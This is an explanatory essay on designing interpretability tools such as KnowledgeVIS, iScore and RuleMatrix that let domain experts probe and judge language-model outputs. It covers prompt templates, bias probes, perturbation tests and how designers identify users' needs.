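# Designing interpretability tools that let domain experts apply their own knowledge to model outputs

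## What these tools do and where their design goals come from

Interpretability tools are programs that help people find out how a machine learning model behaves and why. Many of them show a model's internal workings to users trained to read them. Others display the model's outputs so that a doctor, a linguist or a teacher can judge them using knowledge of their own field. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) describes a tool of this second kind, and one of its examples is the sentence "You could be sick because you are _". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, assigns "pregnant" a probability of 0.209 for the blank. A programmer might only check that the word fits the grammar and that the prediction is fairly strong. A clinician might think of morning sickness, then of the many patients who cannot be pregnant, and wonder how BERT ranks "infected".

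### How a model fills a blank

BERT is a masked language model. Its developers hid random words in sentences from Wikipedia and books and trained the model to guess them, millions of times over. Adam Pearce explains the result in *What Have Language Models Learned?*, a 2021 web page from PAIR, a Google research group on people and AI. At every blank, BERT assigns a probability to each of the more than 30,000 words, word fragments and punctuation marks in its vocabulary.

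A prediction is one of those entries together with its probability. The probabilities at a blank add up to 1, so the 0.209 for "pregnant" is about a fifth of the total. That is a strong preference, since an even spread would have given each entry about 0.00003, but four fifths of the total still went to other words. The probability measures how well the word fits that blank, based on the text BERT learned from, not the chance that a sick person is pregnant.

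An association is a regular link between something in the input and what the model predicts. People test for a particular association by writing inputs called probes. Because one completion can't show that a link is regular, they usually change a word and see how the probabilities change. Pearce's probes show that BERT predicts a higher age for people named Elsie than for people named Lauren, and more typically masculine jobs for Jim than for Jane. Some associations match the world (Elsies do tend to be older). Others are quirks of the training text. For example, 1800, 1900 and 2000 rank high as birth years because round numbers are common in books and on Wikipedia. Even an accurate association can do harm in a downstream task, which is the practical job the model is eventually used for. Hiring software that assumed doctors were men would be discriminating even if most doctors were men.

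Coscia and Endert found that pregnancy was a common prediction across all their prompts of this type, which covered being healthy or sick, happy or sad, and right or wrong. In prompts about what a person needs to do something, BERT predicted "woman", "mother", "wife" or "girl". Compared across many sentences, "pregnant" looks less like medical knowledge and more like part of a tendency to predict words about women. DistilBERT, a smaller version of the same model, did not show this tendency.

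None of this requires looking inside the model, which means examining the numbers it computes between input and output. These include attention weights, which set how much each word in a sentence counts when the model processes another. Several tools display these weights, though researchers still dispute whether they explain a model's performance. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for looking inside also require a deep understanding of model internals, specialised software and direct access to the model's weights, which owners of proprietary models do not give. The findings can also be hard to use. For example, a radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, which a map of active pixels does not show.

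Studying a model only through its outputs can show an association but not where it comes from. For example, Pearce charted how strongly BERT linked various jobs to "he" or "she" for years between 1908 and 2018. The gap narrowed by about the same amount for every job, but in reality some occupations, such as accounting, went from mostly men to mostly women. The mismatch could be due to too little training data, the size of the model or the crudeness of the probe, and the outputs alone don't show which.

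### Who reads the outputs

A domain expert is a person with deep knowledge of the subject a model works on, who may know little about machine learning. A model specialist is trained to build or study the models. Many people are neither. For example, a patient reading an automated summary of a scan can tell whether it is clear, but not whether it is right. A person's role also depends on the subject. A cardiologist is a domain expert on that summary but a layperson when the model is grading school essays.

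Coscia and Endert designed KnowledgeVIS for researchers and engineers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language), including those who download a trained model and adapt it without being experts in deep learning. Their example is a linguist building a classifier for the sentiment of historical documents. All six people who tried the finished system were academic NLP researchers or engineers, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a nurse or a schoolteacher would respond to it.

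There is some direct evidence that experts and developers notice different things. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had two experienced scientists put 68 questions about their own papers to a question-answering system. The scientists and a model developer then labelled what was wrong with the answers. Of the 49 distinct labels they produced, 20 came from both sides, 14 only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. On an answer about testing a microphone array, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist saw that the sequence of tests was wrong. Another answer expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" and continued fluently. In aeroacoustics, BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, and a reader who doesn't know that has little reason to suspect a mistake. The exact counts mean little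 with only two scientists and one developer, all of them co-authors, but the examples are persuasive.

### Four challenges and three goals

KnowledgeVIS is a visual analytics system, meaning that it combines computation with interactive charts to help people reason about data. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) examined 184 papers on such systems for machine learning, all from one conference series between 2016 and 2025. KnowledgeVIS is a useful starting point because Coscia and Endert spelled out which difficulties they were trying to solve. They justified each one using earlier research on language models rather than interviews with prospective users.

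Users first struggle to write a prompt, the text they give the model, that reveals anything. It should resemble the task they care about and be quick to write and adjust. A single prompt is weak evidence because a model may contradict itself when the wording changes, so users need to test several at once and vary one thing at a time. Prompts also have to cover different kinds of relationship. "The capital of France is _" has one right answer, but a model may also have learned several correct answers to a question, or matters of opinion, stereotypes and specialist knowledge, which users may not think to probe for without examples. Finally, the results are hard to sort through because the vocabulary is huge and has no helpful order, and a word may appear under every prompt or only one.

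In reply they set three goals. The tool should give prompting a clear structure, which KnowledgeVIS does with a grid for entering sentences and their variations. It should group prompts and predictions usefully, in this case by collecting words with similar meanings into semantic clusters. And it should offer interactive views, three of them here, that let a user go from a single striking word to a judgement about how the model performs overall. The goals do not pair off neatly with the challenges:

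| Challenge | Structured prompting | Useful grouping | Interactive views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing an effective prompt | Open-ended text boxes | | |
| Testing several prompts at once | A layout for comparing variations | New connections between predictions | Comparison of shared and unique predictions |
| Probing different kinds of relationship | Flexible rules for formatting prompts | New connections between predictions | Links from small comparisons to overall performance |
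| Finding patterns in many predictions | | Less complexity, through groups of related words | Movement between detail and summary |

Coscia and Endert connect the goal of grouping to domain experts, writing that highlighting new connections "could enable domain experts to use their own knowledge" to evaluate predictions more effectively. This is a hypothesis. Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability work on how precisely it specifies an action and on how much evidence shows that the action helps, and a design goal can do well on precision before there is any evidence for it. To test this one, a researcher would have to check whether experts who see the groups reach better conclusions than similar experts who don't.

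Such a test is awkward because nobody can observe knowledge being used. Xing and colleagues had to infer it from what each system displayed, what it let users do and what users then changed. They also separated changes people had made from changes the designers only envisaged. The same distinction is worth making whenever designers say their tool lets experts apply what they know.

### Expert judgement beside benchmarks

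The usual way to evaluate a language model is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, very often against known correct answers (ground truth). Coscia and Endert call this approach "brutally objective" and object that it leaves no room for a researcher's intuition or knowledge of the subject. An answer key for the sick-because sentence would mark BERT's answer "pregnant" right or wrong depending on whether the word was on the list. The mark wouldn't show that the word is reasonable for some patients and absurd for others, or that BERT keeps predicting it in sentences that have nothing to do with illness, a pattern someone has to recognize as odd before anyone can write a test for it.

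Most benchmarks also rely on answer keys. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, while 13% used human ratings. About half (53.4%) came with evidence that they measured what they claimed to. Scores can conflict with expert judgment. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a system for answering questions about COVID-19 research in which experts preferred a version that scored lower on the standard metrics.

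Still, a benchmark with an answer key has a large advantage over an expert's impression, because anyone can rerun it on the same outputs and get the same score. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had judged whether a model's medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones, though part of that pattern is arithmetic, since answer quality was measured from the same physicians' marks. Differences in strictness between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in marks, so replacing the harsh graders would change very little. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.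 Such gaps account for only about 3% of the variation, but designers can address them by making sure the expert sees the whole case.

How much experts agree depends heavily on what they are judging. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, report agreement between physicians ranging from 67% to 95% across five clinical tasks. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, fifteen engineers labelled 300 model responses step by step, using set categories. Their agreement was 0.966 on final answers and 0.781 on individual steps, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they relabelled some responses blind, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.828. Expert judgement can therefore be fairly repeatable if the task is defined tightly enough, but such a task starts to resemble a benchmark and leaves less room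 for the unexpected observations that were the reason for asking an expert.

Poor record-keeping makes things worse, because nobody can properly repeat a judgement without knowing what the judges had to do. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers in which people had judged long generated texts. About half described the instructions given to the judges. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for, even though they gave credit for any mention.

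Experts also overlook errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten more scientists to criticise answers about their own papers. Before they had a checklist, only one noticed fabricated citation details, and only because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. With a checklist of error types, eight found such fabrications. Subject knowledge alone doesn't direct experts' attention to errors, which is a fair argument for tools that help direct it.

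Free inspection by an expert is good for discovering a problem but bad for measuring how common it is, so it makes sense to let experts find oddities first and then turn those into tests that anyone can run. Buckley and colleagues instead trained a language model on physicians' marks from 2 to 46 cases per task. On three of five tasks, the model agreed with physicians at least as closely as they agreed with each other. Such a grader can apply a panel's standards thousands of times, but it may also reproduce the panel's leniency, as Buckley and colleagues suggest may have happened in one of their borderline cases.

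### From single words to whole answers

KnowledgeVIS dates from the period of BERT and similar models, which return a ranked list of single words to fill a blank. Today's text generators write whole answers and often word them differently each time, so any one answer is a sample from a wide range. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers, who found single outputs misleading and large numbers of them overwhelming to read. The researchers also had no agreed way of saying how much two texts differ. One asked whether stories with many different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The three goals still make sense for these models, but a tool now has to meet them for long outputs that change from one run to the next.

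## Finding out what the analysts need

Coscia and Endert took the goals of KnowledgeVIS from earlier research on language models. Designers can also start from the people who will use the tool. This takes longer, but it gives them a chance to discover that their assumptions are wrong. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Identify the users and the decision they face. Zytek (2025), in *Systems for Usable Machine Learning*, also asks what actions the users can take, how long they have, how costly a mistake is and how anyone will know whether the decision was good.
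2. Watch them do the work as they do it now, before showing them anything new.
3. List what gets in their way.
4. Turn each obstacle into a task the tool must support. It helps to write the task as a question a user would ask. For a model that predicts house prices, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, ask how the price of a given house would change if it had an extra bedroom.
5. Write each goal so that someone could find that the tool had failed to meet it.

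The steps overlap in practice, because a prototype often brings out obstacles that nobody mentioned.

### How iScore got its tasks

iScore is a visual tool for people who build software that marks students' summaries. Coscia, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *iScore*, call these people learning engineers, meaning data scientists who work on educational technology. The engineers in question had built iTELL, a framework that turns a static textbook into an interactive website. At the end of each section the student writes a summary, and two language models score it. One scores content (main idea, details, organisation and objectivity) and the other scores wording (paraphrasing instead of copying, and using language beyond the source text). The models learned from 4,690 summaries that human experts had marked. A score of 0 is average and a score of −1 is one standard deviation below average.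 The engineers had to decide whether the models were good enough to put in front of students and, if not, what to change.

The design team included the learning engineers themselves as well as visualisation researchers. They met online over several months, built quick prototypes and used contextual inquiry, which means watching and questioning people as they work. They came away with four challenges and twelve tasks:

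| Challenge | Tasks the tool must support |
| --- | --- |
| Relating summaries to their scores | Score several aspects of writing separately; compare many summaries at once; use expert-marked summaries as a reference |
| Comparing versions of a summary | Show how a revision changes the score; try different kinds of revision; keep a history of texts and scores; reopen earlier versions |
| Understanding the model's behaviour | Compare changes in the input with changes in the output; examine the attention weights |
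| Connecting overall behaviour with details | Summarise the links between all tokens at once; compare tokens, layers and heads; examine one layer and head closely |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. These models process them in 12 layers of 12 heads each, and every head has its own attention weights.

The three tasks in the last row came from the engineers' need for an overview that they could narrow down, because there are too many weights to read. If each token has a weight for 256 tokens around it, in every head of every layer, a source text and summary totaling 700 tokens, or about 500 words, have 700 × 256 × 12 × 12 weights, or about 26 million. Texts in iTELL regularly run to more than 4,000 tokens, which means over 150 million weights.

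In the feature that came out of those tasks, the user selects a single token and sees two heat maps, which are grids of coloured cells. Each row is another token, and the columns are layers in one map and heads in the other. After choosing a layer and a head, the user can read the source and summary as ordinary text, with a coloured underline showing each word's weight.

Coscia and colleagues wrote down the whole chain, so a reader can check it. The first of the three tasks was to summarise the links between all tokens at once. The heat maps do this only in part, because they show the links from one selected token and the user has to drag a slider to see the rest. Still, one engineer found a flaw in his model by dragging the slider. The other rows of the table led to a view that automatically alters a summary and re-scores it, and to a dashboard of scores.

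The engineers wanted to see attention weights because they train the models and can change them. A writing teacher looking at the same scores could do little with a heat map of layers and heads. If the team had spent those months with teachers, the table would probably look different.

### What the word "expert" leaves out

Coscia and colleagues describe the engineers as domain experts, but that label doesn't describe them well. They were graduate students who worked across linguistics, the learning sciences and NLP. They also trained language models, so they were model specialists too, though one was fairly new to deep learning.

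*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid to describe what people know, in place of a label such as "domain expert". One side of the grid lists three kinds of knowledge: formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill in applying that theory with tools) and personal (drawn from a person's own experience and values). The other side lists what the knowledge is about: machine learning, the subject of the data, or the milieu, meaning the physical and social setting in which people use the model.

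| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using standard toolkits | Tricks of the trade, such as which settings tend to work |
| Subject of the data | Symptoms and treatments; case law | Using medical devices or document search | Memories of similar cases |
| Milieu | Theories about society, such as how lending excluded some districts | Familiarity with virtual assistants and recommendations | Values and cultural knowledge |

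A doctor and a patient who know no machine learning would rank the same on a scale of expertise in that field, but they may need different explanations of a model's diagnosis. The doctor has used other clinical devices that make mistakes. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners drew on such experience to expect errors from a model and to think up cases for testing it. A designer could present the model's uncertainty to them the way a familiar device does. The patient may know a lot about living with the illness and nothing about the device, and might learn more from examples of similar people.

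The milieu row is easy to forget. An explanation of a refused loan might correctly include the fact that the model's training data contained few successful loans from the applicant's district. Someone who knows that banks refused to lend there for decades will read that explanation very differently from someone who doesn't.

Suresh and colleagues also separate what people know from what they need, and they sort needs into three levels. The top level is long-term goals, such as understanding the model and trusting it, which no tool can deliver directly. The next is objectives, such as improving a model or justifying or contesting a decision. The lowest is tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, a patient contesting a decision and a doctor deciding how much weight to give the model both need to detect discriminatory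 behaviour.

To test the framework, they used it to classify the users described in 58 papers. Formal knowledge of the subject came up in 19 papers, instrumental knowledge in 17 and personal knowledge in 12. The exercise shows that the framework can describe a wide range of users. Nobody designed a tool as part of it, so it didn't test whether the framework helps designers build better ones.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found three roles within organisations. Builders design, train and install models. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, check the models against their knowledge of the subject, the product or the law. Consumers use the outputs to make decisions. One person can hold several of these roles. A physician, for example, might well help to test a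 model and later rely on it.

People can want different things from the same model. At a bank, compliance staff want to know that no input creates a legal problem, while sales representatives want to know what would turn a refused loan into an approved one. Several interviewees in finance also asked business analysts which variables ought to matter before any model existed. This uses expert knowledge early, takes little effort and needs no visualisation.

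However, 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers. Hong and colleagues found them through acquaintances, who then suggested others. Their findings about domain experts' needs therefore come mostly from people who build models for those experts. Some of these builders admitted to a "curse of knowledge", meaning they had trouble telling what their colleagues didn't know.

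### One tool for several audiences

When several groups will use a tool, its designers can give each group its own part, as *Outcome-Explorer* does (Hoque and Mueller, 2021), or build a single view for the group they care about most. Hoque and Mueller interviewed ten people who had used online services for things like credit cards and insurance but had no expertise in algorithms. Most said they repeatedly changed their answers to get a better decision and wondered why a friend had received a different one. Their questions were close to those Hohman and colleagues had collected from machine learning researchers and practitioners, who, unlike the interviewees, could build a model.

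Outcome-Explorer therefore has a creation module for experts and an interpretation module for everyone. Its models are causal graphs, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An expert builds and corrects the graph. Anyone can turn a knob on a variable, such as property tax, and watch the predicted house price change.

In a test, 18 people without machine learning expertise made 47% fewer changes to variables that had no effect on the outcome when they used the graph than when they used SHAP, a popular method that credits each input with a share of a prediction. This benefit is plausible because the graph shows directly which variables lead to the outcome. But the test did not compare ways of serving a mixed audience, so only the interviews and common sense support using separate modules.

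*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) has a single view, meant for domain experts who know little about machine learning. It is built around four questions: what the model has learned, how certain it is of each piece of knowledge, what it uses to make a given prediction, and where it is likely to fail. RuleMatrix trains a list of if-then rules to imitate the model, then displays each rule as a row and each input as a column. One rule for a diabetes model predicts the disease when plasma glucose is above 176, and a doctor can judge that without knowing what a neural network is. However, the doctor is checking an imitation of the model, and the 22 rules for the diabetes model matched its predictions 91% of the time.

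Ming and colleagues tested the view on nine people, six of them graduate students in computer science. The participants answered nearly all the questions correctly, but the questions were about reading the display, such as which rule had the most data behind it, and none required a medical opinion. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully validated the method with domain experts.

The choice between the two designs should depend on the tasks. Building a causal graph and exploring a finished one are different tasks, so it makes sense to separate them. If a doctor and a data scientist both want to know where a diabetes model fails, one view may serve both, and they can discuss the same picture.

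### The users' own words

Designers need to know whether users can read the inputs, as well as what tasks they do. Zytek's team worked with child welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. A model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that an investigation would lead to the child's removal from home within two years. The team first watched the screeners work without the model for two days. The screeners spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it weighing risk factors against protective factors. The team then watched 19 screeners and supervisors use the score on past cases. The participants tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own view, and some didn't know what it meant.

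Machine learning specialists call a model's inputs "features", but the screeners in the sessions preferred "factors". They also preferred to describe a factor's contribution as "risk" or "protective" rather than "positive" or "negative". They found true-or-false values hard to interpret, so "child has siblings: false" became "child does not have siblings". The model used the child's age as a number and also had a separate yes-or-no input for each age band, so the tool could show age as both very important and irrelevant. Zytek's team merged these inputs and added up their contributions.

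Rewording inputs has limits. The tool showed that two missing parental birth dates lowered the risk score, and one screener could not imagine why that would be protective. Zytek treats this as a confusing input, but the screener may equally have spotted an association that makes no sense, which is what such a tool is meant to help experts do. Designers should describe strange inputs in plain words without hiding them. People who debug the model also need a way back to the original inputs.

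Users sometimes want more detail than the model's features provide. In other projects that Zytek describes, security analysts wanted the raw logs of network requests so they could see exactly which sites a suspect computer had contacted, and clinicians wanted the original signals from their patients. Online instructors instead wanted several measures of coursework combined into a single measure of participation.

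Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, recommend working through "bridges", people who understand both the field and how it uses machine learning. Users have little time and, without experience of machine learning, find it hard to say which explanations would help, while developers struggle to master the field's language and routines. In the child welfare project, the bridges were social scientists who worked on the model and organised the researchers' contact with screeners.

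This advice comes from experience on two projects, which were not compared with projects that lacked a go-between. A go-between can also misjudge what users need. In the wind turbine project, a monitoring team reviews predictions of brake pad failure and prepares a summary for the engineers who decide what to do. If designers talk only to the monitoring team, they will learn what that team believes the engineers need. A go-between is best used to arrange and interpret meetings with users, as in Colorado, rather than to replace those meetings.

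### How this step fails

Designers sometimes guess what analysts need. RuleMatrix, for example, is based on four sensible questions that its designers thought doctors and bankers would want answered. A good guess can save months, but if the designers then test the tool on computer science students, real experts have no chance to object during either design or testing.

Asking people directly can fail too, because they find it hard to ask for something from a technology they have never used. Hohman and colleagues therefore built a working prototype to use as a technology probe, a tool for finding out what people need. They had already interviewed nine machine learning researchers and practitioners and drawn up six capabilities, each with example questions. They then gave the prototype to 12 professional data scientists and found that having something concrete to use kept the discussion of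 interpretability grounded. In Colorado, the screeners' trouble with uninterpretable inputs did not come up in interviews and emerged only when they worked through simulated cases with the tool.

iScore illustrates a third problem. The three engineers who evaluated it had also helped to design it, and all three had experience with iTELL. Designing with users is a good way to build something they want, but it says little about anyone else. Some of iScore's tasks may reflect what scoring engineers need in general, and others may reflect one team's choice of model. An easy precaution is to keep a few users out of the design sessions and show them the task list afterwards. If they don't recognise the obstacles, the designers have learned this before building anything.

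### Making a vague goal testable

"Support insight" is a common goal for these tools, but no tool can fail to meet it, because almost any remark a user makes will count as an insight. Like understanding and trust in the framework of Suresh and colleagues, the goal is too high-level to test directly.

Zytek and colleagues faced a similar problem with the goal of making wind turbines more efficient, and they considered three measures. Total downtime was close to what the company cared about, but too many other things affect it. Comparing brake pad failures with inspections was more specific, but only about one pad fails each month, so a trial of reasonable length would include too few failures to be conclusive. They leaned towards the share of alerts that engineers investigate further, which is practical to track. However, a persuasive display could raise this share by leading engineers to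 investigate more false alarms.

Now suppose that the iScore team had begun with "support insight into the scoring model". A testable version might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

> Within 30 minutes, learning engineers who did not help build the tool or the model will correctly judge whether a suspected weakness is real in at least eight of ten cases, on average. They will also average at least two more correct judgments than similar engineers who can only enter a summary and read its score.

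The users are now specific people, and they exclude the designers' colleagues. The task comes from the engineers' actual worry that students might game the system. One suspected weakness might be that a student can raise the content score by shuffling copied sentences. The measure is how many cases users judge correctly, which requires ground truth. Researchers could get it by making each change to several hundred summaries and re-scoring them. If the users were writing teachers, the task would also change, because teachers need to judge whether a score is fair to a student rather than which part of the model to fix.

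The threshold has two parts because guessing would get about five out of ten right, and because some weaknesses may be obvious without any tool. The team must set the threshold before seeing any results, based on how much a missed weakness would harm the students. If engineers with the tool average 8.5 and engineers without it average 8, the tool has not met its goal.

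## Helping users test associations

A user who suspects that a model links two things has to turn the suspicion into sentences for the model to complete. KnowledgeVIS provides a grid with two columns for writing them:

1. In the left column, the user types a template, which is a sentence with an underscore where the model must predict a word. An example is "If you want to [subject] then you need a _."
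2. In the right column, the user lists subjects, the words or phrases that will take the place of "[subject]". Entering "learn", "drive" and "fly" turns this template into three prompts.
3. To see whether the wording matters, the user adds a row with a reworded template, such as "Anyone who wants to [subject] should find a _", and enters the same subjects.
4. The user picks a model from a list and sets how many predictions to retrieve for each prompt.

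The results have the same layout as the input, with subjects grouped under their template, so the user can compare two subjects or two wordings side by side. BERT's top predictions included "car" and "map" for "drive", and "pilot" and "wings" for "fly".

Coscia and Endert designed the displays for up to about ten prompts at a time, with 30 to 200 predictions each. They expected an empty grid to be daunting, so they added buttons that load ready-made examples about medical knowledge, stereotypes and general knowledge. Users can then replace the subjects in an example with others.

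### Changing one thing at a time

Coscia and Endert used the grid to compare PubMedBERT, trained on medical papers, with SciBERT, trained on scientific papers. They took two questions from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and turned each into two fill-in-the-blank sentences with similar meanings but different grammar, then swapped key phrases.

PubMedBERT's predictions depended on phrasing. With "therapeutic anticoagulation" (treatment to stop blood clotting), it predicted words like "ideal" and "imperative". With "anticoagulation therapy", which means much the same, it predicted "costly" and "complex". It also made some positive predictions for "patients" that it did not make for "humans". If a user had compared a sentence about therapeutic anticoagulation in patients with one about anticoagulation therapy in humans, the predictions would have differed, but the user couldn't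 have known which change was responsible.

SciBERT's predictions depended mostly on the grammar of the sentence rather than the phrases inserted into it. For one question, it favored "recommended" in one version of the sentence and "not" in the other, whichever phrases Coscia and Endert inserted. A user with a single template would have thought SciBERT very consistent. The grid revealed the problem by combining every subject with more than one wording.

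Trying the combinations also matters because two changes together can have an effect that neither has alone. Coscia and colleagues describe a session with iScore, the tool for examining models that mark summaries, in which an engineer edits two plagiarised summaries. Reordering the copied sentences slightly raises both the content and wording scores. Paraphrasing them raises both, content more than wording. Doing both raises the content score further but lowers the wording score, which someone who had tried each change separately would have expected to rise.

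It can also be hard to change only one thing. A participant in the KnowledgeVIS study tried "A [subject] a day keeps the _ away" with various fruits. Apples and bananas led to "gospel", "wine" and "god", while durians led to "demons", "plagues" and "apocalypse". The participant saw a bias against less common fruits and attributed it to a lack of training examples. But durians are also Asian, and apples are in the original proverb. Testing quinces (uncommon but Western) and mangoes (common but tropical) would help separate rarity from region. A bigger problem with the participant's reading is that keeping demons and plagues away is good, so if the predictions reflect the verb, they are favorable to durians.

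Finally, a difference can come from the tool's settings. Coscia and Endert found many contrasts by looking for words that appeared under one prompt but not another. If the tool retrieves 30 predictions, a word ranked 30th under one prompt and 31st under the other will look like a clear contrast. Before relying on a missing word, the user should retrieve more predictions and compare its probabilities under both prompts.

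### "Long" and "short"

In the medical example, PubMedBERT associated "long" with "expensive", "dangerous" and "bad", and "short" with "safe", "convenient" and "simple". These associations persisted when Coscia and Endert changed other phrases in the sentences. They worried that the model was missing important syntax and reacting only to "long" or "short", perhaps because of its training on PubMed articles. They concluded that it might be hard for PubMedBERT to unlearn such strong associations.

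A less worrying explanation is that long operations and hospital stays often do cost more and carry more risk. A model that correctly identified what was long, and had learned some medical facts, could make the same predictions.

To separate the two explanations, a user needs sentences for which they predict different things. It helps to have a single number for how favourable the predictions are. Let U be the total probability of a list of unfavourable words, such as "bad", "dangerous" and "expensive", and F the total probability of a list of favourable ones, such as "good", "safe" and "simple". Then define

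lean = log₂(U / F)

A lean of 0 means that the two lists are equally probable, and each extra point doubles the odds in favour of the unfavourable words. The effect of the swap is the lean with "long" minus the lean with "short". For example, suppose that U is 0.06 and F is 0.015 with "long", which gives a lean of 2. With "short", U is 0.01 and F is 0.08, a lean of −3. The effect is 5 points, so "long" multiplies the odds of an unfavourable word by 32. (These numbers are made up.)

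The following probes would be a reasonable start:

| Probe | Prediction if the model reacts only to the word | Prediction if it takes account of what is long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A long/short operation is _. | "Long" is less favourable | "Long" is less favourable |
| A long/short remission is _. | "Long" is less favourable | "Long" is more favourable |
| The operation in the long/short report is _. | "Long" is less favourable | Little difference |
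| The operation is not long/short, so it is _. | "Long" is less favourable | "Long" is more favourable |
| A six-hour/ten-minute operation is _. | Little difference | "Six-hour" is less favourable |

Sentences like the first one can't separate the two explanations, however many the user tries, because they fit both. The second is probably the best test. A remission is a period without signs of disease, so patients want a long one, and a clinician would think of this example much sooner than a programmer would. If the results are mixed, with "long" very unfavourable for operations and slightly unfavourable for remissions, the model probably accounts for the meaning to some extent, but not enough.

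Leaving out the adjective ("An operation is _") would show whether "long" makes the predictions worse or "short" makes them better. Running the same probes on BERT, which was trained on more general text, would test the suggestion that the effect comes from training on medical papers. If BERT shows an effect of the same size, PubMed is not needed to explain it.

### Probes that the tool writes

iScore can write some of its own probes. It makes a perturbation, which is a small controlled change, to a student's summary, runs the scoring model again and subtracts the original score from the new one. It then underlines the altered text in a colour that shows the difference. There are four kinds of perturbation, and each can mislead in its own way:

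| Perturbation | What it can reveal | What else could change the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace each word with its synonyms, one at a time | Whether the model rewards certain vocabulary | The synonym may have the wrong sense, or lose a plural or past-tense ending |
| Correct the spelling of the whole summary | How much spelling affects the score | Some of the correction methods also disturb punctuation or sentence structure |
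| Mask each token in turn | Which words or punctuation marks the score depends on | A text with a gap in it is unlike normal writing |
| Mask each sentence in turn | Which sentences the score depends on | The summary also gets shorter, and other sentences change position |

In the session that Coscia and colleagues describe, more complex synonyms generally raise the content score, which the engineer considers reasonable. But synonyms that are not in the source text tend to lower the wording score, although the model is supposed to reward language beyond the source. The engineer decides to retrain the models on more complex summaries. It would have been sensible to check first that the synonyms were grammatical in their sentences, because iScore inserts their dictionary forms.

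The spelling test has a similar weakness. One of the three correction methods ignores punctuation, and an engineer who used iScore found that removing punctuation lowered both scores drastically. If the scores drop after the spelling is corrected, the cause might therefore be punctuation rather than spelling.

The most dramatic finding was that masking the first sentence of a summary cut the score from some models by nearly 90%. One explanation is that the first sentence of a good summary states the main idea. Another is that the model computes its score from a marker at the start of the input and gives too much weight to whatever comes next. The engineer who found this favoured something like the second explanation. Some evidence supports it: the effect was weaker in models that the team had retrained to give weight to the whole summary. A direct test would be to move the main idea to the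 end of the summary and then mask each sentence again. If the score depends on the main idea, masking the last sentence will now cause the large drop.

These perturbations also miss some kinds of dependence. If two sentences both state the main idea, masking either one may leave the score unchanged, and the user may conclude that neither matters. Coscia and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts. Computing these would take even longer, and perturbation was already the slowest feature of iScore.

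### What users and tools each miss

Users who write their own probes draw on what they know. One participant in the KnowledgeVIS study tried "The [subject] ate the _" with different animals. The models mostly got singular and plural foods right, but predicted that cows as well as wolves eat meat. The participant was checking whether the models distinguished the roles different animals can play in an action, a question that swapping synonyms would not have raised.

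Automatic probes don't require anyone to suspect an association first. iScore masks every sentence in a summary, including ones an engineer wouldn't think to remove. But it makes only the kinds of change its designers programmed, and none of its four perturbations reverses the meaning of a sentence. A teacher would surely want to know whether a summary keeps its high score if it claims that sunbathing prevents skin cancer, but would have to type in that change.

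Ready-made examples influence what users ask. Coscia and Endert describe specific findings from four of their six participants. Two of the four worked on the medical example, and the other two wrote their own sentences. This suggests that examples help people who need a starting point, but also that many people will stay close to them. The stereotype example covers race, religion and politics in the United States. A user in India who loads it may spend an hour on categories that matter less there and never test associations about caste.

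A simple precaution is to ask users to write down two or three suspicions of their own before the tool shows them any examples. Coscia and Endert did not compare users who saw examples with users who didn't, so it is unclear how much this would help.

The two approaches work well together. The expert can choose the contrast, such as long and short remissions, and the tool can produce many rewordings of it. Coscia and Endert suggest having a language model propose related concepts, and one of the iScore engineers asked for automatic rewriting of whole sentences. The expert should still read the rewordings, since some might change the meaning.

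### Models that write whole answers

Templates and subjects also work for models that generate text. *Revealing the Unwritten* (Spinner, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2025) describes generAItor, a tool that lets users put a placeholder in a prompt and list replacements for it. For each replacement, the tool draws a tree of the model's most probable continuations, with their probabilities, and shows the trees side by side. The trees come from beam search, which extends several continuations at once and drops the less probable ones at each step.

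Spinner and colleagues asked a model for the current GDP of India and varied only the number of spaces at the end of the prompt. The model gave a reasonable answer when there was no space, but produced an endless series of line breaks when there was one. It had probably learned to treat a space and a dollar sign as a single token, so it could no longer start its answer in the usual way once the space was already in the prompt. Domain experts are unlikely to guess this, so a tool for them should handle such details automatically, for example by removing stray spaces.

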